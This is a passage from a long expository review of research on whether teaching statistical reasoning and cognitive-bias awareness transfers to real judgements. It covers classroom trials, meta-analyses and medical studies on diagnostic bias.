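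The course made no difference on two other questions. In one, students had to criticise a large study of whether marriage harms athletes' performance. In the other, they had to decide whether the more talented of two squash players should choose a tie-breaker of one point or five. A longer contest is a larger sample, so it favours the better player. Someone who wins 60% of points will win a one-point tie-breaker 60% of the time and a best-of-five tie-breaker 68% of the time.

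Fong and colleagues had no explanation for these failures. The squash question was the only one of the four that asked what somebody should do, while both successes came on questions that asked students to explain something that had already happened. One question is weak evidence, but students who can explain a rookie's decline might not think of that explanation when deciding how much to pay him.

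### Two weeks later

Fong and Nisbett (1991) tested how long the benefit of a short lesson lasts. They taught people the law of large numbers with three examples, either from sport or from ability testing. They then tested each person on one of the two subjects, either immediately or two weeks later. On the immediate test, the lesson helped people about as much in the subject they had not practised as in the one they had. After two weeks, trained people still used the rule more than untrained people in both subjects, but the benefit had shrunk in the unpractised subject.

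The fading suggests that the examples taught people both the rule itself and how to recognise samples in a particular subject, for instance by thinking of a match as one draw from a player's possible performances. Someone who had practised on sport would still recognise a small sample in a match report, but might miss one in a set of exam results. Tests given straight after a lesson, while the rule is still fresh, will therefore make far transfer look easier than it is.

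Ploger and Wilson (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning*, replied that although training produced a statistically significant improvement, most of the college students still did not apply the rule to the problems. This is a fair objection to expecting one lesson to make people reason statistically as a routine, but it doesn't contradict the finding that a minority had learned something they could use elsewhere.

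### Two years of graduate school

A graduate degree provides far more practice than a short lesson. Lehman and colleagues tested new graduate students in four fields at Michigan and retested many of them two years later: 24 in psychology, 87 in medicine, 77 in law and 18 in chemistry.

Some of the questions were about statistics and research methods. In one, a mayor defends his police chief by pointing out that crime has fallen by 12% since the chief took office. Students had to choose the fact that would most weaken this defence, which was that crime had fallen by 18% in the two most similar cities nearby. Looking for a comparison in the same way would have exposed the weakness in the example about married baseball players.

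Other questions used the logic of "if P, then Q", like the card puzzle in the detective game. One asked which health forms an airport official must turn over to check that everyone entering the Philippines has been vaccinated against cholera. The official needs to turn over the form of the person who is entering and the form that lists only typhoid.

On statistics and methods, the psychology students improved a great deal and the medical students substantially, while the law and chemistry students did not clearly improve. On the "if P, then Q" problems, students in psychology, medicine and law all improved, but chemistry students did not. This pattern fits what students learn in each field. Psychologists and doctors have to draw conclusions from variable data, and lawyers often have to work out the conditions under which people may do something. Early training in chemistry requires little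 of either. Lehman and colleagues do not consider this a fault in chemistry.

Practice at the test is unlikely to explain the results, because reasoning scores did not rise when Lehman and colleagues retested separate groups of medical and law students after about six weeks. General intellectual growth is also unlikely to explain them, because students in all four fields made similar, small gains in verbal reasoning. But the psychology and chemistry groups were small, and the students had chosen their own fields. People who choose psychology may be more ready to learn this kind of reasoning than people who choose chemistry.

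Lehman and colleagues then compared first-year and third-year students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The table shows their average scores, adjusted for differences in admission test results.

| Field | Statistics and methods, first year | Statistics and methods, third year | "If P, then Q", first year | "If P, then Q", third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (social science) | 40.5% | 64.2% | 32.7% | 51.6% |
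| Psychology (natural science) | 47.4% | 36.1% | 53.3% | 36.1% |
| Chemistry | 29.0% | 33.8% | 39.3% | 31.3% |

Only the social-science psychologists' gain in statistics and methods was clearly larger than chance would explain. The gain is big, but it comes from comparing 17 first-year students with 15 different third-year students. Lehman and colleagues also separated the two kinds of psychologist only after noticing that psychology students overall had gained less than those at Michigan, so the contrast between the two kinds is more a suggestion for later research than a finding.

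In Lehman and Nisbett's 1990 study of undergraduates, psychology and social science students again improved in statistics and methods, but this time natural science and humanities students improved most on "if P, then Q" problems.

### Rules that do not carry over

A rule needs more than a clear form to be useful outside class. Lehman and colleagues cite experiments by Patricia Cheng and others in which neither an intensive lesson on "if P, then Q" nor a whole course in logic improved people's performance on card puzzles. A short lesson on obligations did help. People seem to have little intuitive grasp of the logical rule, but they understand what it means to need permission. When Cheng and Keith Holyoak rewrote the puzzle as an abstract rule about permission, about 60% of people solved it, compared with about 20% for the original.

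The law of large numbers may carry over so well because people already half understand it. Fong and colleagues avoided problems that almost nobody solves without training, and warn that short lessons may not help with such problems.

There is some evidence that teaching can help with harder problems. In the Linda problem, people read a description of a woman who sounds like a feminist, and many judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Agnoli and Krantz (1989) found that training with Venn diagrams, which show one group inside another, reduced such errors. Truong (2022) replicated the result in a master's thesis and found that the training still worked when its purpose was hidden.

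These results also qualify Kahneman's advice that children should learn to slow down. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) argues that slowing down might help people check a first impression if they know the relevant rule, but those who don't know it may only apply the wrong method more carefully.

### Quick ratings and probation cases

Even people who know the rule may use it only when they have to explain themselves. *Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes* (2009) describes two experiments that used the training developed by Fong and colleagues and tested for belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument as stronger because one agrees with its conclusion. The bias disappeared when trained people had to justify their assessment in writing, but not when they rated the arguments on a scale. Explicit instructions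 intended to make people set their beliefs aside did not reduce the bias.

This limits what the earlier experiments can show, because most of them asked for written answers and the telephone survey asked students to explain things aloud. It also suggests that any course could easily add a requirement to write down reasons for important decisions.

These researchers came closest to studying professional decisions in two experiments with new probation officers, who have to judge whether an offender will commit another crime. *Improving Probation Decisions Through Statistical Training* (Fong, Lurigio and Stalans, 1990) reports that officers who had learned the law of large numbers used statistics more often when answering open-ended questions about probation. When predicting outcomes in ten realistic cases, trained officers also gave more weight to base rates, but only for high-risk offenders.

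People who tend to neglect base rates usually judge better when they use them more, as the forecasting tournament suggested. But the experiment measured how officers used information in written cases, not whether they correctly predicted which offenders would commit another crime. An officer who gives a base rate too much weight, or applies one from the wrong group of offenders, could score as more statistical and still make worse predictions.

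## Bias lessons in ordinary classrooms

Schools and universities can reach far more people than courses for probation officers or intelligence analysts. After Elon Musk tweeted that young people should learn about cognitive biases, a team led by University of Queensland researchers spent three years looking for randomised trials of teaching students about them.

### The average effect

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 such trials with 10,941 participants. The average standardised effect, pooled from 160 results in 41 of the trials, was *g* = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would put the average trained student at about the 60th percentile of untrained students, with a range from the 56th to the 65th across the confidence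 interval. The effect is about half the size of the first-year effect in the forecasting tournament.

The interval shows how precisely the average is known, not how much the lessons differ in effect. If the 41 studies had equal weight, an interval this wide would mean that their results typically differed from the average by roughly 0.4. Chance alone would produce differences of about 0.14 in trials with 200 participants, which is roughly the average size of these trials. So some lessons probably work much better than others, and some may not work at all.

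Two of the researchers describe the differences in a blog post, *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?* Overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback, while confirmation bias was "almost impossible to budge". Games worked better than lectures, and teaching several biases together worked better than teaching one at a time. Swaryandini and colleagues also list representativeness among the biases that seemed hard to overcome. In the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), Michael Noetel, one of the team, says that hands-on practice with feedback works better than lessons that only explain what a bias is.

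These comparisons are weaker evidence than the average, because they are mostly between different trials. Researchers who build a game may also give longer lessons, recruit keener students or write tests that suit the game. Students may have improved on overconfidence partly because they became less confident in general, as seems to have happened with the Canadian intelligence analysts. The detective game showed a much larger improvement on confirmation bias than these lessons did, perhaps partly because its developers compared players' scores with their own earlier scores, while the review compared trained students with controls.

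### How far to trust the average

Reviewers use "risk of bias" to mean weaknesses in a trial that could push its result in one direction. For example, students who know they are in the special class may try harder on the test. Swaryandini and colleagues judged the risk to be high or unclear in all 54 trials. "Unclear" may only mean that a paper leaves out details, but it is still striking that no trial was rated low risk.

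They also found some risk of publication bias, which arises when trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published. This can inflate an average considerably when trials are small. With 50 students in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. If journals published only significant improvements, every published trial of that size would show an effect of at least about 0.4, even if the true effect was 0.1. Journals are less strict than that, but a weaker preference for significant improvements could still account for part of the 0.26.

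The biggest gap in the evidence concerns decisions outside class. Swaryandini and colleagues conclude that lessons can reduce bias on the tasks they target, but that nobody yet knows whether this changes real decisions much. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, an earlier review that was not limited to students, found only 12 articles that tested retention or far transfer. These articles described 17 experiments, all of which measured retention, but only one study looked at real transfer.

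### An 18-minute video on bias

Martini, Floris and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of interventions against science disinformation in high school students*, tested a bias lesson under ordinary school conditions. They randomly assigned 100 classes, mostly around Milan and Turin, to one of three video lessons or a control group. The main analysis included 2,288 students, with an average age of 16.

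Every class first heard a ten-minute introduction about reliable news and misinformation. The bias group then watched a video lasting 18 minutes and 34 seconds, in which a researcher explained the main biases that affect how people judge online information while slides showed examples of each. This approach targets biases such as confirmation bias and the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a claim more after hearing it repeatedly. The slides also included questions, which students had time to answer before the video went on.

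The second lesson taught students to check sources. Its video showed a researcher investigating a report about polar bears by checking other websites ("lateral reading") and looking over the search results before choosing one ("click restraint"). The third lesson described five misleading tactics: emotional content, conspiracy theories, impersonation, discrediting opponents and trolling. The control group saw one of the videos, but only after taking the test.

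For the test, students used their phones to judge three posts drawn at random from a set of 16. The posts were mock-ups of Instagram posts, with content taken from real items on the web. Half made claims that professional fact-checkers had shown to be false or misleading, and the other half made claims supported by published research. One post reported that the Black Death had reshaped the genome of Europeans. Students rated each post from 1 (completely invalid) to 6 (completely valid), and scored more points the closer their rating was to the correct end of the scale.

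None of the lessons significantly improved accuracy. The estimate for the bias lesson was −0.02, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.13. These figures appear to be in log-odds, the usual unit for this kind of analysis. Multiplying by 0.55 converts them approximately to standardised effects, so the top of the interval is about 0.07 for a single rating. For a student's average over three ratings, which is less noisy, it would be at most about 0.12. This is still below the lower end of the interval in the review, so the Italian trial gives good evidence that the video did not have an effect as large as the review's average on this test.

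However, Martini and colleagues did not test the students for the biases themselves. Students may have learned nothing about confirmation bias, or they may have learned about it but found that it did not help with the posts. The second explanation is plausible because someone who has never thought about medieval plague and DNA has no favourite belief to protect. To assess a post about them, that person needs some knowledge of genetics or a way to check the source.

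The source-checking lesson did give students such a method. They were more likely than the control group to say they had used it, and those who used it were more accurate. But too few used it for the lesson to clearly raise average accuracy. Students chose whether to check sources, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

### Learning to distrust everything

Students in the control group were more suspicious than gullible. They rated false posts as invalid 77% of the time, but they rated true posts as valid only 32% of the time. If they saw equal numbers of both, they would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who called every post invalid. The introductory talk about misinformation may have added to their suspicion, and so may the sources, since Martini and colleagues deliberately chose outlets that few students would know.

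The lesson on misleading tactics made this worse. Students who took it judged false posts more accurately and true posts less accurately, because they gave both kinds lower ratings. Applied to the control group's figures, the reported changes would raise the share of false posts rejected from 77% to about 81% and lower the share of true posts accepted from 32% to about 27%. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the lesson had no effect on overall accuracy.

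This lesson would have looked like a success if the test had used only false posts. Not all inoculation lessons have this fault, since Biddlestone's short warning about five pitfalls did help people tell real headlines from fake ones. Martini and colleagues also found the effect in an exploratory analysis, but could no longer detect it one to four weeks later. They found no clear rise in distrust after the lesson on biases.

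Still, many people start where the Italian students did. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles with more than 194,000 participants from 40 countries. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true (*d* = 0.32). A lesson full of examples of deception corrects the wrong error for people who already reject too much true news.

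### Three months of critical thinking in English lessons

In *Can the Infusion Teaching of Critical Thinking Improve Chinese Secondary Students' Critical Thinking*, Fan (2024) tested a programme longer than a single video in four rural schools in Sichuan, China. Fan randomly assigned 21 English teachers either to include critical thinking in their lessons or to teach as usual. The teachers had 2,055 pupils aged 13 to 14, of whom 2,011 took the tests at both the start and the end of the programme.

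The programme began with seven weekly lessons of 40 to 45 minutes. Pupils first learned to ask whether a statement was clear, accurate, relevant and logical, then to evaluate information, identify assumptions and draw inferences. In one lesson, half the class argued for shorter school days and half against, and each side judged whether the other's points were relevant and convincing. Pupils then applied these skills to the English textbook in six tasks of about 20 minutes each, which brought the total to about seven hours.

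Before and after the programme, pupils answered 15 multiple-choice questions from established critical thinking tests, with different questions each time. Pupils in the programme got 1.09 more questions right than before, while the control group got 0.71 more. The difference is about four tenths of a question, or a standardised effect of 0.14.

In Fan's doctoral thesis, *A study of the impact of the infusion method of critical thinking*, pupils improved mainly in recognising assumptions, making deductions and drawing inferences. They did no better at interpreting information, and Fan observed that the teaching on one such skill, telling correlation from causation, may have been unclear. The gains were larger among younger pupils and those from poorer homes.

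Even the small overall gain could be due to chance. Fan assigned teachers rather than individual pupils, and pupils with the same teacher share that teacher's skill and a classroom atmosphere. Twenty-one teachers therefore provide much less information than 2,011 separately assigned pupils would. If only 2% of the variation in pupils' progress came from differences between teachers, the margin of error would be about ±0.15, slightly more than the effect itself. Fan concluded that the 44 missing pupils could not have reversed the result, but that check does not address this problem.

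The programme did not improve marks in Chinese, maths or English. Pupils in the programme made slightly less progress than the control group (a difference of −0.10), but they had started half a standard deviation behind, which makes the comparison less reliable. Several people in the study thought the exams did not reward critical thinking. One teacher said pupils who applied the lessons to reading questions would struggle to choose the expected answers.

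Another teacher offered an incident from an ordinary English lesson as proof that the programme worked. The teacher had played a video, and the whole class said it was fake, even after the teacher told them it was true. The pupils did give reasons, such as a building that suddenly disappeared, and a teacher's word is not conclusive evidence. But if the video was genuine, the class had confidently reached the wrong answer, and the teacher counted this as better thinking. Reports that pupils have become more critical therefore do not show whether their judgements are more accurate.

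### A worthless ring and a useless drug

Some large classroom trials do find clear benefits. In *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024) tested a 90-minute session on causal illusions, in which people believe that one thing causes another although the two are unrelated. They worked with 1,668 pupils in 40 Spanish schools and randomly assigned existing classes to this session or to a workshop on astronomy and space travel.

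Instructors began the session by handing out metal rings and falsely claiming that a new material in them improved physical and mental performance. Pupils wore the rings while solving a maze and playing a memory game. Volunteers then did balance and stretching exercises, first without the ring and then with it, so that practice and warming up would improve their second attempt. By the end, 90% of the pupils thought the ring worked at least a little.

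The instructors then revealed that the ring did nothing and explained how the pupils could have found out. They pointed out that most people recover from a cold anyway, so a remedy has to do better than no remedy. They also asked pupils to imagine testing a fertiliser on plants in rainy Bilbao and comparing them with untreated plants in the Sahara. The lesson let pupils experience being wrong themselves, which may have overcome the belief that only other people are biased.

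In the test, pupils played a doctor with a new drug and 40 patients. They decided whether to treat each patient, saw whether that patient recovered, and then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The drug was useless, because 75% of patients recovered with or without it. A pupil who gave it to 36 patients would typically see 27 of them recover and have only four untreated patients for comparison. Treating 20 patients would make it much easier to see that the recovery rates were the same. Pupils who had taken the session treated 53% of patients, compared with 66% in the control group, and gave the drug lower ratings.

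Martínez and colleagues report this effect as *d* = 0.48, and as 0.27 six months later. Their test statistics show that these numbers are rank correlations, which are on a different scale. A randomly chosen trained pupil would rate the useless drug lower than a randomly chosen untrained pupil would about 74% of the time, and about 63% of the time after six months. By the definition of *d* that other researchers use, the effects are about 0.9 and 0.5, so the session was considerably more effective than the published figures suggest.

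The researchers also checked whether the lesson had made pupils distrustful in general. Pupils tested a second drug that worked, raising the recovery rate from 12.5% to 75%, and the two groups rated it about equally. A lesson that had only made pupils suspicious would have lowered ratings of both drugs. The Italian test used true posts for the same purpose, and any trial of a bias lesson could include a similar check.

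However, the test was close to the lesson, since both involved deciding whether a product works by comparing people who use it with people who don't. Barberia, Tubau and colleagues (2018) acknowledge this objection to an earlier version of the lesson and test in *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs*. The six-month test replaced the drug with an injection meant to make aliens harmless, but kept the same problem structure. The researchers also hadn't assigned classes at random, and the control group came from other classes in the same schools. The follow-up is good evidence that pupils remembered how to test a treatment, but it doesn't show that they would notice a missing comparison in an advertisement.

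### A semester of practice

The university class that Bishop and colleagues studied gave students far more practice. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, for example someone who eats a chocolate bar, gets acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Once students agreed that this was a poor argument, the teacher spent the rest of the semester giving them harder cases, such as whether capital punishment deters crime, and reminding them of the rule when they forgot it. The class directly tried to teach students to notice when a rule applies, which Kahneman thought training could not do.

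The class had large effects on four biases, with effect sizes from 0.91 for inferring causes from correlations to 2.01 for honouring sunk costs (continuing with something because of money or effort already spent). It had no clear effect on the gambler's fallacy, such as expecting tails after a run of heads, but students had made few such errors to begin with.

Students had chosen the class themselves, and only 28 of the 113 trained students took the test 16 months later. That test used new examples but kept the earlier format, in which students read a statement of facts and a conclusion, then rated how well the facts supported the conclusion. The students may have recognised it as the kind of exercise they had practised for months.

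Bishop and colleagues also included two reasonable arguments to check for excessive scepticism. After 16 months, trained students rated these 3.7 and 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.2 and 6.3 for the other students. Those gaps are much smaller than the gap for a bad argument about sunk costs, which trained students rated 1.9 and the others rated 4.2. The class clearly taught more than distrust, although it may also have made students slightly too sceptical of reasonable arguments.

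### Why the results differ

A positive average is compatible with a lesson that does nothing, particularly when lessons vary as much as these.

| Lesson | Teaching time | What the test measured | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian video on biases | 19 minutes | Judging science posts | None found |
| Chinese critical thinking programme | About 7 hours | General critical thinking questions | 0.14 |
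| Spanish session on causal illusions | 90 minutes | Judging whether a treatment works | About 0.9, then 0.5 after six months |
| American critical thinking class | One semester | Spotting the errors the class had taught | 0.9 to 2.0 on four of five biases |

Teaching time alone cannot explain why the Italian video failed, since 90 minutes in Spain achieved much more than seven hours in China. More time may help when teachers use it well. In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues report that a four-month programme on health misinformation for 13,500 students in the Indian state of Bihar improved their ability to tell true information from false. But the programme also taught facts about health and tried to change social norms, so its success does not show that a longer bias lesson would have worked in Italy. A proper test of teaching time would randomly assign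 students to shorter and longer versions of the same lesson, which none of these researchers did.

The effects are more closely related to the similarity between lesson and test than to the hours of teaching. The Spanish and American students were tested on problems with the same structure as those in class, while the Italian students had to apply general warnings to unfamiliar scientific claims. This suggests that much of the pooled effect comes from tests that resemble the lesson. However, the pattern is based on only four studies, which also differed in country, age, subject and teaching style.

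Martini and colleagues tested whether inattention explained the lessons' failure. Classrooms were sometimes hard to manage, and 23% of students failed at least one attention check, but excluding these students did not reveal an effect. One check asked what was in the video, so it could exclude only students in the groups that had already seen one. This should have made the lessons look better, because the students who remained in the trained groups were more attentive. Inattention may have weakened the lessons, but it doesn't explain the whole failure.

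They also suspect that watching a video was too passive. Their experiment could not test this because all three lessons were videos. The idea fits the Spanish session, where pupils took part in a demonstration that fooled them, and the review, where games worked better than lectures. To test it, researchers would have to teach the same content to some classes by video and to others through practice with feedback, for the same length of time.

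Selective publication, which is visible only across many trials, could explain why the published average is higher than the true one, but not why one particular lesson failed. The Italian researchers registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance, and they published their result even though it contradicted those hypotheses. If more researchers did this, the published average might well fall.

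A failed result in a future trial would be much more informative if every student took two tests, one with problems like those in the lesson and one with real posts, both true and false. If trained students improved only on the first test, they would have learned the lesson but been unable to apply it elsewhere. If they improved on neither, the teaching itself would be the problem, and a longer or more active lesson would be worth trying before studying transfer.

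## Teaching doctors about diagnostic bias

The Italian students who watched a video on bias may have known too little about plague or genetics to apply what it taught. Doctors know far more about the cases they judge, so if learning the names of biases helps anyone at work, it ought to help them. They also have room to improve, since they get an estimated 10% to 15% of diagnoses wrong.

### The patient before

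Availability bias means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Suppose a doctor sees a patient whose chronic diarrhoea is caused by inflammatory bowel disease, and then one whose chronic diarrhoea is caused by coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. Inflammatory bowel disease is still fresh in the doctor's mind, so it seems more likely than it is, and the doctor may overlook findings that point to coeliac disease.

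The shortcut is often useful, because common diseases come to mind easily. A recent case can even be good evidence. Viral hepatitis can spread between people, so a doctor who has just treated it has some reason to suspect it when the patient's neighbour also has yellow skin. But finding bowel disease in one patient doesn't make it more likely that a stranger has it.

Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency doctor, has catalogued 32 biases that might affect a diagnosis. He proposes teaching doctors "cognitive forcing strategies", in which they learn to recognise situations where a bias is likely and make themselves do a check. For example, a doctor who finds one fracture on an x-ray would look for another.

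### A seminar on stopping to check

Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014), tested this remedy on 191 final-year medical students from McMaster University in Canada who were on four-week placements in emergency medicine. The 145 students in the first eight placements took a 90-minute seminar, while the 46 in the next three had the same time for private study.

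The seminar covered availability bias and "search satisficing" (ending the search after finding one problem). Students learned to watch for these biases in their own thinking and counter them, then practised on cases with x-rays or electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). More than three weeks later, the researchers hid six test cases in the 48-question exam at the end of the placement.

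| Type of case (two of each) | What the researchers counted | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two problems, such as a heart attack and an irregular heartbeat | Students who looked for a second diagnosis | 52% | 48% |
| One problem, such as a child's broken elbow | Students who gave a second diagnosis that was wrong | 64% | 77% |
| An uncommon disease that resembles a common one, such as a lung abscess that looks like pneumonia | Students who gave the uncommon disease | 45% | 45% |

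None of these differences is clearly larger than chance would produce. Both groups reported a nonexistent second problem more often than they looked for a real one, so stopping too soon does not seem to have been their main difficulty. Nearly all of them found the first problem in the two-problem cases, but they could not reliably tell whether there was a second, and a reminder to keep looking doesn't teach them how to tell.

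The trial has weaknesses. Sherbino and colleagues assigned students by date instead of at random, and a curriculum change left them with few students in the control group. They had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points. If the seminar had helped as much as the detective game seemed to help in the motor racing case (13 points), they would have had about an even chance of detecting it.

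The students may also have forgotten some of the seminar after three weeks, but that is probably not the whole explanation. *The Effectiveness of Cognitive Forcing Strategies to Decrease Diagnostic Error*, an earlier pilot by the same team with 56 students, found no benefit even on an immediate test, although it lacked an adequate control group. Sherbino and colleagues suggest that beginners work through cases slowly and deliberately, so they may not make the quick, intuitive mistakes that the seminar was designed to prevent. If so, experienced doctors might gain more from it.

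### Learning how similar diseases differ

In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) tried teaching doctors about diseases instead of biases. They randomly assigned 91 residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals to practise on either diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea or diseases that cause jaundice.

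The exercise took two hours. For each written case, residents gave a diagnosis, then listed the findings that supported it, those that counted against it, and any they would have expected but did not see. They did the same for the alternative diagnoses. They then picked out the "discriminating features", findings strongly associated with only one of the diseases. Finally, they compared their lists with those of four experts and marked what they had missed.

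A week later, the researchers tried to induce availability bias in a session presented as two unrelated studies. In the first part, residents read several cases with a diagnosis attached and estimated how likely each diagnosis was to be correct. One of the cases was either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis. In the second part, they diagnosed new cases, of which three resembled inflammatory bowel disease and three resembled hepatitis, though all six were other conditions.

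Residents earned one point for a correct diagnosis and half a point for a partly correct one. The table shows their average score per case.

| | Had just seen a similar-looking disease | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Had practised on this group of diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Had practised on the other group | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Among residents who had just seen a similar-looking disease, those with relevant practice scored 0.16 higher than the others (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27). They also wrongly diagnosed that disease half as often, an average of 0.30 times in three cases compared with 0.60.

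In the table, the misleading case appears to have lowered residents' scores by 0.12 points on diseases they had not practised and by almost nothing on those they had. Mamede and colleagues put the first figure at 0.17, but their comparison mixes the effect of bias with the effect of practice. They compared residents' scores on diseases the residents had been biased on but not practised with the same residents' scores on diseases they had practised but not been biased on.

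The trial gives good evidence that the exercise improved diagnosis of the practised diseases (p = 0.02). The evidence that it helped more after a misleading case than without one is weaker, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.17). So the exercise may simply have made residents better at diagnosing these diseases, whether or not anything had biased them.

The exercise closely resembles AOT, because residents had to look for evidence against their first answer. All of them spent two hours doing this, so if the general habit had been enough, they should have done equally well on both groups of diseases. They did better on the diseases they had practised, so at least part of the benefit must have come from what they learned about those diseases. We can't tell from the trial whether the habit also helped, because every resident practised it.

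The method is laborious because each group of similar diseases needs new cases, whereas a bias lesson that worked would apply to every patient. Mamede and colleagues expect that doctors would have to repeat the exercise to keep the benefit. They tested residents only on written cases that contained all the necessary information, whereas a doctor at work has to decide what to ask and which tests to order.

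### Bias or missing knowledge

These trials are part of a long dispute about why doctors make mistakes. Croskerry and others think that biased thinking causes many errors, and that awareness of bias and deliberate checks can prevent some of them. Geoffrey Norman, who helped run the McMaster trial, and colleagues including Sherbino and Mamede argued in 2017 that a lack of knowledge matters more and that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce errors.

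Royce, Hayes and Schwartzstein (2018), in *Teaching Critical Thinking*, replied to Norman with evidence from malpractice claims. Of more than 23,000 cases analysed, 20% involved diagnostic errors, and reviewers found a lapse in reasoning in 73% of these. They attributed only 3% of all cases to a lack of knowledge. The doctors had usually heard of the right disease but had not considered it.

Comparing 73% with 3% is misleading, because the first is a share of diagnostic errors and the second a share of all cases. Reasoning lapses occurred in about 15% of all cases, roughly five times as many as knowledge gaps. That is still a large difference, if the reviewers classified the errors correctly.

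Norman and his colleagues give a good reason to doubt malpractice reviewers' judgements of bias. They describe an experiment in which specialists in diagnostic error looked for biases in accounts of how a doctor had handled a case with two equally likely diagnoses. The specialists hardly agreed on which biases were present. They also found twice as many when the account ended with the doctor being wrong, although the doctor's reasoning was identical. Malpractice reviewers nearly always know that things went badly, so they may see bias in reasoning that would have looked sensible if the patient had recovered.

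"Did not consider the disease" could also reflect either poor reasoning or a lack of knowledge. A doctor who knows what coeliac disease is may still fail to consider it because they don't know which findings distinguish it from inflammatory bowel disease. A reviewer would probably record this as a lapse in reasoning, but the residents' results suggest that better knowledge of the diseases could prevent it.

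Royce and colleagues have stronger evidence in an experiment by Krupat and others, who introduced contradictory information halfway through four cases. Senior doctors were no more accurate than residents or medical students, and were more likely to stick with their first impression. If errors came only from missing knowledge, the senior doctors should have done best. But Norman's group cites other studies in which experienced doctors made fewer errors than junior ones, so four deliberately misleading cases may not be typical.

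The two sides also disagree about whether doctors should slow down. In several experiments, doctors told to be thorough did no better than doctors told to be quick, which is evidence against the idea that hasty intuition causes most errors. Royce and colleagues object that in one of these trials the "thorough" group spent only about 20 seconds longer on each case and had not been taught how to reflect. This is a fair objection to the trial, but it doesn't show that teaching them would have worked.

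In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (2026), Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues gave 58 medical students cases that contained distracting findings. They conclude that such findings cause mistakes by making students settle on a diagnosis too early. Mamede, who stresses the role of knowledge, was one of the researchers, so people who hold that view do not deny that bias exists. But in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues still give knowledge the central role in diagnostic skill. The practical disagreement is over whether knowing about a bias protects a doctor from it.

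### Do qualified clinicians gain more?

Royce and colleagues argue that medical students are the wrong people to test. Students may lack the knowledge to find the right answer even after they notice a bias, and may have seen too few patients for availability bias to mislead them.

Some evidence from qualified staff supports this argument. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals learned about biases and ways to counter them before diagnosing written cases of possible bipolar disorder in children. They made fewer errors than the comparison group, but the cases were designed to provoke particular biases, so the test probably resembled the lesson more than ordinary practice does.

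Other results are less encouraging. Norman and colleagues cite a workshop for family medicine residents, after which supervisors rated the residents no better at recognising bias or at diagnosis. They also describe a one-year course for internal medicine residents, which Royce and colleagues count as a success because its effect on awareness lasted a year. Residents who took the course could define biases better, but they spotted an average of only 2.6 of the eight biases in videos. The researchers did not measure whether the residents made fewer diagnostic errors.

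*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) describes a randomised trial with medical professionals from Britain, Ireland and North America. Participants diagnosed written cases designed to induce bias, some with a tool that prompted them to check their thinking. Monash Health's *Cognitive Bias Scoping Review* (2019) reports that the tool had no measurable effect, although interviews suggested that it improved the subjective quality of doctors' thinking.

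This failure is particularly informative because O'Sullivan and Schofield consider bias an important cause of error and had predicted that the tool would work. Norman and Sherbino were already sceptical of bias training, so a reader might suspect that they hadn't done all they could to make their seminar work. O'Sullivan and Schofield's later trial also prompted doctors during the task, so the doctors didn't have to remember a lesson.

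Reviewers disagree about this evidence. AHRQ PSNet, an American government website on patient safety, summarises a 2016 systematic review as showing that both cognitive forcing and guided reflection consistently helped. In guided reflection, doctors go back over a case and list evidence for and against each diagnosis, much as the Brazilian residents did. Mamede and colleagues point out that the successful methods before theirs all gave doctors instructions while they were diagnosing. Those successes therefore do not show that a lesson beforehand will help.

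### Errors in real patients

Recent summaries of the research differ. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for new residents, calls the research mixed but says it tends to show a benefit on a variety of measures. *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis* (2026) reports that many current methods have little or no effect on diagnostic accuracy or medical error. The summaries may differ partly because they count different outcomes. *Effects of a 60-Minute Lecture About Diagnostic Errors for Medical Students* (2024), for example, measured changes in students' attitudes to errors but not whether the students made fewer errors.

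Researchers propose bias training much more often than they test it. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care; a scoping review* (2025), on emergency care before patients reach hospital, found that education and training were the most commonly proposed remedies but found no study that had evaluated their effect. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* (2026) cites a review in which only five of 77 nursing studies on bias had tested any intervention. A broader review, *How and When Should Clinical Reasoning Be Taught in Undergraduate Medicine* (2025), reports that its trials were small and their results varied widely.

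None of the trials of bias training described here counted confirmed errors in real patients. Royce and colleagues, who support such training, acknowledge that nobody has conclusively shown that it improves patients' outcomes.

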